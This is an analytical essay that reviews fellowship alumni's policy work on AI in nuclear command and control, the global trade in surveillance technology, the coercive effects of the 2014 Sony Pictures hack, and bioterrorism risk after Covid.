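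### Kimball's proposals for 2026

Daryl Kimball, the Fall 1989 fellow who now heads the Arms Control Association, wants governments to go further. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech he gave in Italy in July, Kimball argued that AI would probably make a nuclear miscalculation more likely. He repeated much of the case in September in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). He credited the research of two colleagues, Xiaodon Liang and Michael Klare, who alone wrote the association's 2023 report on emerging technologies.

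Kimball fears that AI will help countries find and continuously track the missiles, submarines and bombers their rivals depend on for retaliation, a concern that extends Klare's argument about drone swarms. It is unclear which countries would gain most from better tracking. Christopher Ford, a former senior State Department arms control official, points out that Russian and Chinese submarines patrol relatively small, protected areas near home, where they might become easy to detect sooner than American submarines in the open ocean. He also notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) that a country might find a submarine but be unable to sink it.

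Kimball also worries about false confidence, a point he takes from *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) by Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. When software merges satellite images, radar tracks and intelligence reports into one picture, the result can look more certain than the evidence behind it. Leaders may not know that AI helped produce it, because a language model used for an ordinary intelligence assessment can influence nuclear planning several steps later. Kraig had described bad data spreading between computers in much the same way. Engineers in 1998 knew what caused the Y2K fault and roughly when it would occur, but nobody knows this about errors in a model trained on data.

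Kimball expects AI to speed up military operations until people can no longer oversee them properly. An algorithm might devise a list of responses for commanders, who under stress tend to trust a computer's advice over their own judgment, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

He wants the nuclear powers to promise, preferably in a binding agreement, to keep human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI that helps with early warning should have no physical connection to launch systems, and no AI-assisted software should select nuclear targets. Governments would report on their use of AI to a standing group of experts, and independent auditors would check their practices. He also wants the nuclear powers to abandon plans for prompt retaliation.

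The physical separation is a sensible precaution against software starting a launch by itself, but a president could still order a launch based on false information from the same software. The ban on AI in targeting would be hard to enforce. A government can count another country's missile silos from space, but it can't see what software was used to choose the targets, and Kimball does not explain how auditors would get access to such secret software.

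### A human in the loop

Almost everyone in this debate supports keeping a human in the loop. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Kimball, Russia told other governments in May 2026 that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear affairs.

These promises differ in scope. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States has separately promised to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions, and "informing" could cover everything from satellite data to a briefing paper. The nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how to apply the principle of human control.

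Ford calls the Biden–Xi statement "low-hanging fruit". He thinks fully autonomous nuclear systems are unlikely, because control of nuclear weapons is the last power that national leaders would hand to a computer. He acknowledges one exception, the Soviet Perimeter system, which was apparently meant to launch Moscow's remaining weapons if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes and contact with the General Staff was lost. As far as he knows, Russia still has it.

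Ford may be too quick to conclude that the promise is easy, since it could be much harder to keep in a war than in peacetime. He himself sees "some logic" in letting AI fight autonomously once an all-out nuclear war has begun, when the aim is to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons as fast as possible, and he admits that this would hardly be consistent with what Biden and Xi said.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), another of the fellowship's hosts, has a different objection. Its study *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, November 2025) calls a human in the loop potentially "necessary but insufficient". The study team interviewed 32 experts and did not seek a consensus. The interviews support this conclusion less than they might appear to, because the concern came from earlier conversations among NTI's advisers, and the team set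 out to find risks that human control would not address. The interviewees also included Ernest Moniz, a co-chair of NTI, and Ray Rothrock, one of the study's funders.

The argument is still good. An adversary could deceive the person in charge of a launch system, perhaps with faked recordings of trusted advisers or corrupted sensor data, instead of breaking into the system. Several interviewees feared this would lead to "good decisions based on bad information". One warned that a president might read a polished briefing from a language model and assume experienced staff had already weighed the evidence.

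Two former fellows have some connection with NTI's work in this field. Shaw and colleagues thanked James McKeon, a Fall 2014 fellow at the Stimson Center, and others at NTI for expert input. Sylvia Mishra was the Spring 2018 fellow at NTI. The Scoville Fellowship's list of *Bulletin* articles includes only one of hers, a 2021 piece about President Biden's budget that she wrote with two others. Her testimonial about technology and deterrence is therefore evidence of what she learned as a fellow, not of research on AI in nuclear command.

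A hypothetical false alarm shows what human approval can and cannot do. Suppose an AI program combines satellite and radar data and reports that 200 missiles are heading for the United States when there are none. The president has a few minutes to respond.

If the fault is in the program, an officer can check the original satellite data, see no launches and reject the warning. Something similar happened in 1979, when a training tape simulating a Soviet attack ended up in a live warning computer. The raw satellite data exposed the mistake, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000). *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) describes how American duty officers in that period had one set of displays with direct data from some sensors and another with analysis by NORAD, the North American air defense command. Checking was routine, with 1,500 to 2,000 conference calls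 a year about possible threats. An automatic launch system would have no such check, so the rule helps here.

Suppose a hacker has corrupted the satellite data itself. The officer finds that the two displays agree. Everyone has followed the rule, but the president reads the false warning and orders a launch. If two displays were each wrong once in 1,000 times and failed independently, both would be wrong only once in a million. If both depend on the same bad data, the figure goes back to one in 1,000, however many people check the displays. The same problem limits NTI's suggestion that several AI models should vote on whether a warning is real. No large nuclear attack has happened, so developers would need artificial data to train the models, and models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

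Human approval can also fail when the original data is correct. If the program delivers its warning with a confident summary and a ranked list of counterattacks, the officer may not use the remaining minutes to look for an error. Ford takes this risk seriously and mentions reports that Israeli operators treated the output of Lavender, an AI targeting program, as if it were a human decision. He still thinks AI could improve on the current system, in which a president probably has only a limited set of prepared options and little time to change them. That is persuasive if the attack is real, but better options would not help a president discover a false alarm and might even distract from checking for one.

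Independent sensors and more time would help more than another signature. A president who planned to retaliate only after warheads had exploded could not start a war over a false report of missiles in flight, which is why Kraig and Kimball wanted to move away from rapid retaliation. The main objection is that the land-based missiles could be destroyed during the wait, leaving the country dependent on its submarines. If AI eventually makes submarines easy to find, governments will be more reluctant to wait at the same time as they come to rely on AI to assess whether an attack is real.

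## Digital surveillance, cyberattack and biosecurity

Ishan Sharma is the clearest known example of a fellow who worked mainly on emerging technology after the program made it a category. He joined the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in Fall 2020, not long after college, and led a project on countering digital authoritarianism, the use of computers and networks to watch and control a population. FAS had announced that he would also work on biosecurity, but his known publications from the fellowship are about surveillance.

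### How surveillance technology works and spreads

Cameras are of limited use to the police if nobody has time to watch the footage. Sharma (2021), in *A Strategy to Blend Domestic and Foreign Policy on Responsible Digital Surveillance*, cited an estimate that people view only 2 percent of it. Software can now follow hundreds of video streams at once, combine them and send an alert when someone behaves unusually. Facial recognition can help identify the person. Other products search the data that phone apps pass to advertisers, which can reveal where someone has been, and the customer may need little more than a phone number to start the search.

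Chinese companies often sell surveillance equipment with free installation, servicing and training. According to Sharma, more than 80 countries had bought it. Many sales go through distributors, or through firms that combine several manufacturers' products, so a manufacturer can say it doesn't know who ended up with its cameras. Chinese companies had also proposed every facial recognition standard at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, over the previous three years. The proposals covered monitoring people in public places and storing data on their race. Western suppliers were involved in abuses too, and European Union aid had paid for surveillance equipment and training in the Middle East, Africa and the Balkans.

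In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found 1,636 export deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China had 250 (about 15 percent) and the United States had 215 (about 13 percent), so China led the market but did not dominate it. The two countries differed more in who their customers were than in how many deals they made. The average autocracy or weak democracy had made 2.2 deals with Chinese companies and 0.8 with American ones, while the average strong democracy had made 1.6 with Chinese companies and 2.4 with American ones.

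Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance systems from China in years of political unrest. Their purchases had not been rising beforehand, and unrest did not have the same effect on their purchases of other advanced Chinese technology. This is good evidence that some governments wanted the systems to control protest, but much weaker evidence that the systems worked. Democratic institutions deteriorated at about the same time, but the purchases may not have caused this, since a government that is cracking down may well both buy cameras and weaken the courts.

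### What Sharma proposed

Sharma published two pieces on the subject in February 2021. He wrote the *Strategy* memo for the Day One Project, a collection of science and technology proposals for the Biden administration. His report, *A More Responsible Digital Surveillance Future* (2021), argued that digital surveillance technology had made authoritarian government more stable and accessible than ever. Both pieces count as placement work, since Humanity in Action's *Ishan Sharma* (2021) still listed him as a Scoville fellow that month.

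The memo makes eleven recommendations. Several concern American police, because Sharma thought the United States could hardly ask other countries for restraint while its own police departments bought surveillance tools under secret contracts. His central proposal was a federal Digital Surveillance Oversight Committee to certify products. A company selling software that it says recognizes emotions, for example, would explain the software's purpose, how well it worked and whether a less invasive alternative existed. Government specialists would test it and check the supply chain, and the public would ideally have up to three weeks to comment. The company would have to renew its certificate every three years.

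Sharma hoped certification would prevent a race to the bottom, but he describes it as optional. That seems to be a mistake, because the least scrupulous companies could decline to apply. He later interviewed more than 40 people for the project, including activists, police chiefs and surveillance industry experts. Several industry representatives told him that "self-regulation will not work", as he reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *Surveillance Technology & the Global Decline in Democracy*.

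Sharma also wanted to require cities to set up a public privacy commission, like the one in Oakland, California, before receiving federal grants for surveillance equipment. Courts can strike down grant conditions that are too coercive, but he argued that this one would survive because federal money makes up only a small part of police budgets, so a city could refuse it fairly easily. The condition might still have a large effect, since federal grants are a primary source of money for surveillance equipment.

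Sharma wanted the government to control exports according to their intended use, so that it could block equipment meant for mass surveillance or spying on dissidents. He preferred a new partnership with the European Union to changing the Wassenaar Arrangement, an existing export control agreement, because changes there require unanimous consent and he expected members such as Russia to refuse. He also proposed that Congress spend $30 million on a Democratic Surveillance Accelerator for five or six companies. The companies would build in safeguards, such as software that detects misuse and locks the system, and in return would get faster licenses to export to countries where democracy was at risk.

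The accelerator is the most controversial of these ideas. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, interviewed Sharma on *The Cyberlaw Podcast* in March 2021. Baker said he disagreed "profoundly" with Sharma, though he thought Sharma defended himself ably, and predicted that Sharma would lose friends on both the left and the right (Baker, 2021). Critics of surveillance have reason to object, because the United States would be subsidizing these tools and speeding up their sale to governments that might soon use them against opponents.

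Sharma replied that refusing to sell would not keep the tools out of those countries because there were too many other suppliers. He said American companies could at least attach conditions, provide training in privacy and civil liberties, and change what buyers expect from a surveillance system. He thought a guarantee against secretly copying customers' data would help American companies compete with Chinese ones.

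This reply works better for some buyers than for others. A mayor worried about crime might accept a system that restricts its own use, especially if it keeps the city's data safe. A government that has just faced mass protests and wants to identify the protesters has every reason to buy a system without those restrictions. Beraja and colleagues' findings on unrest suggest that such governments are an important part of the Chinese companies' market. The accelerator might therefore help in cities and countries whose leaders already accept limits, but it probably wouldn't help much in the places Sharma worried about most.

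His advice that democracies should set an example at home is easier to defend, and other researchers have given it too. Brookings' *Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption* (2022) recommended that the United States and its allies show they could use AI surveillance responsibly at home. Like Sharma, it also recommended proposing alternative facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union.

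Sharma later moved away from contrasting democracies with autocracies. In his reflections on the project, he preferred to talk about "digital repression" and to ask how and why someone had developed and used a system before asking which country it came from. This approach fits the trade figures better than his earlier emphasis on China. But in the same piece he claimed that surveillance had "virtually inoculated" authoritarian rulers against revolts, which goes well beyond the evidence.

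Sharma's work reached a fairly wide audience for that of a recent graduate. Besides the podcast, he presented it at an academic research symposium. BBC World Service radio, a TEDx event and the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief also featured it, according to the biographical note with his 2022 article. Any effect on policy is much harder to find. The Biden administration's Summit for Democracy produced an Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative that resembled one of his recommendations, but he did not claim to have inspired it.

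The 2022 article, a plan for a democratic model of surveillance, appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that September, after the fellowship had ended. The program's list of fellows' *Bulletin* articles omits it. With it, the list would have four clearly technological articles instead of three, and it would be the only one of the four by a fellow who started after the program adopted the phrase "emerging technology threats".

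Sharma stayed at the Federation as an adviser and fellow but changed subjects. He helped design regional economic development strategies for a $1 billion federal competition and led an initiative on industrial strategy, according to the Federation of American Scientists. He then became Principal Assistant Director for Industrial Innovation at the White House, according to the Scoville Fellowship's *Ishan Sharma*. The fellowship did not lead to a career in surveillance policy, though it may well have helped him into government.

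### Coercion and the Sony hack

The program's list of fellows' articles in *War on the Rocks* includes one on the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures but doesn't name its author. The article's byline is Travis Sharp, the name of a Fall 2006 fellow at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Sharp wrote *On Cyber Coercion* (2017) as a doctoral student at Princeton, about ten years after the fellowship, so this is alumni work.

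Coercion uses threats or harm to make resisting look more painful to a victim than complying. Cyberattacks are awkward tools for this because they depend on secrecy, while a victim can only give in to a demand it knows about. Sharp thinks attackers can get around this problem and apply pressure by inflicting repair costs, lost business and reputational damage. They can also destabilize the victim's leadership by releasing embarrassing information and setting managers against one another.

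Sony had made *The Interview*, a comedy about two reporters assigned to kill the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un. In November 2014, hackers released confidential information, including embarrassing emails and several unreleased films, according to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy. They also wiped Sony's computers, leaving many unusable, Lawfare recounted. The hackers demanded little publicly at first, but then threatened a "bitter fate" for people who went to see the film and told them to remember September 11, 2001. North Korea denied involvement but called the attack a "righteous deed".

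Sony dropped plans to release the film in Asia, and North American theaters backed out of showing it. On December 17, 2014, the hackers seemed to have clearly won. *This Comedy Writes its Own Sequel as Tragedy* (2014), published that day, described the attack as the first major, successful and very public use of cyber operations to change someone's behavior. But Sony soon reversed itself and released the film online and in fewer theaters.

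Sharp still considers the operation broadly successful. He writes that it cost Sony $80 million, reduced the film's audience and led a top executive to step down, while North Korea faced only new, mostly symbolic sanctions.

The claim about the audience is shaky because a small change in how full the theaters are assumed to be reverses the result. About two million people watched the film online and perhaps a million in theaters, for a total of perhaps three million. Suppose it had opened normally on 2,000 screens, with 225 seats each and four showings a day. Over a four-day holiday weekend, about 3.6 million people would have seen it if the theaters had been half full, which is more than the actual total, but only about 2.9 million if they had been 40 percent full, which is slightly less.

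It is also unclear how much of the coercion came from the hack. The theaters withdrew after a threat of violence against their customers, which someone could have made by telephone. They had not lost any computers or emails. The hack probably made the threat more believable, because it had shown that the people behind it were capable and angry. But that makes Sony a case of hacking combined with a terrorist threat, so it is weak evidence of what hacking can achieve by itself. The executive's departure cannot explain Sony's decisions in December either, because she did not step down until the following February, although fear of losing their jobs may have influenced Sony's managers.

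Sharp expects readers to object that Sony was a weak target, a film company facing a state. He calls this "both true and irrelevant" because the United States might one day want to coerce a weaker opponent, perhaps to stop a genocide. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the case has no practical use. But Sharp also wants the United States to reorient its technology investments, intelligence collection and military doctrine toward imposing costs and destabilizing leaders, and one partial success against an easy target isn't enough to justify that. A government has police, soldiers and often control of the press, and it may find it harder to back down in public than a film studio does.

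### Biosecurity before and after Covid

Vicki Johnson worked on biosecurity at the Stimson Center in Spring 2005, about twenty years before the earliest known program flyer to mention "global health security". According to Stimson's list of its fellows, she contributed research to the plan for converting former Soviet bioweapons facilities, which could have fit the program's older category of biological weapons. In a testimonial for the Scoville Fellowship, she calls biosecurity a "niche field" and says the scholars and officials she met helped her early career. At 30 she became policy director of a federal commission on children and disasters. The program chose this testimonial for its home page, so it isn't a neutral measure of what placements usually achieve.

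Philipp Bleek, the former fellow who wrote about drone swarms, turned to bioterrorism long after his placement. In August 2022 he, Zachary Kallenborn and the terrorism researcher Gary Ackerman argued in a *Bulletin* article that Covid probably hadn't helped bioterrorists. They had made the case at greater length that May in *Going Viral*, a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

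The fear they addressed was reasonable, because terrorists might conclude from Covid that a disease could do more damage than any bomb. The pandemic had killed more than a million people in the United States and forced the Navy to evacuate most of the crew of an aircraft carrier. The International Monetary Fund expected it to cost the world economy $12.5 trillion through 2024.

Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek thought the pandemic "probably has not moved the needle much" on bioterrorism, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *From the Editor*. Bioterrorism was rare before Covid, and they expected it to stay rare, though they acknowledged that the pandemic might encourage apocalyptic cults. For most other groups, a contagious disease is a poor weapon because it could infect their own supporters and would be hard to direct at a particular enemy. Seeing the damage a pandemic does also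 doesn't give anyone the skill to start one.

The pandemic also gave governments practice in controlling outbreaks. *Pandemic Raises Spectre of Bioterror* quotes the study's point that mask mandates, stay-at-home orders and rapid vaccine development would probably also help against a contagious agent in a terrorist attack. That practice may help less than it seems to, since people who resented the restrictions might be less willing to accept them again. Faster vaccine development is the more dependable gain because it requires less public cooperation.

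The conclusion is convincing, but it concerns only the effect of Covid. The three researchers accepted that the threat might grow for other reasons, including new technology. Their article is therefore no reason to dismiss the worry that AI could give more people the necessary skills, since that worry has little to do with what terrorists learned from the pandemic.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the fellowship host that studied AI in nuclear command, also has a biological program, which helped create the Global Health Security Index, a comparison of countries' readiness for epidemics. The program has also worked on screening orders for synthetic DNA and on safeguards for AI tools used in biology. There is no known record of a Scoville fellow working in the program. Sylvia Mishra, the Initiative's Spring 2018 fellow, describes her work as nuclear policy. Christopher Colletta, its Spring 2021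 fellow, does not mention his subject in his testimonial.
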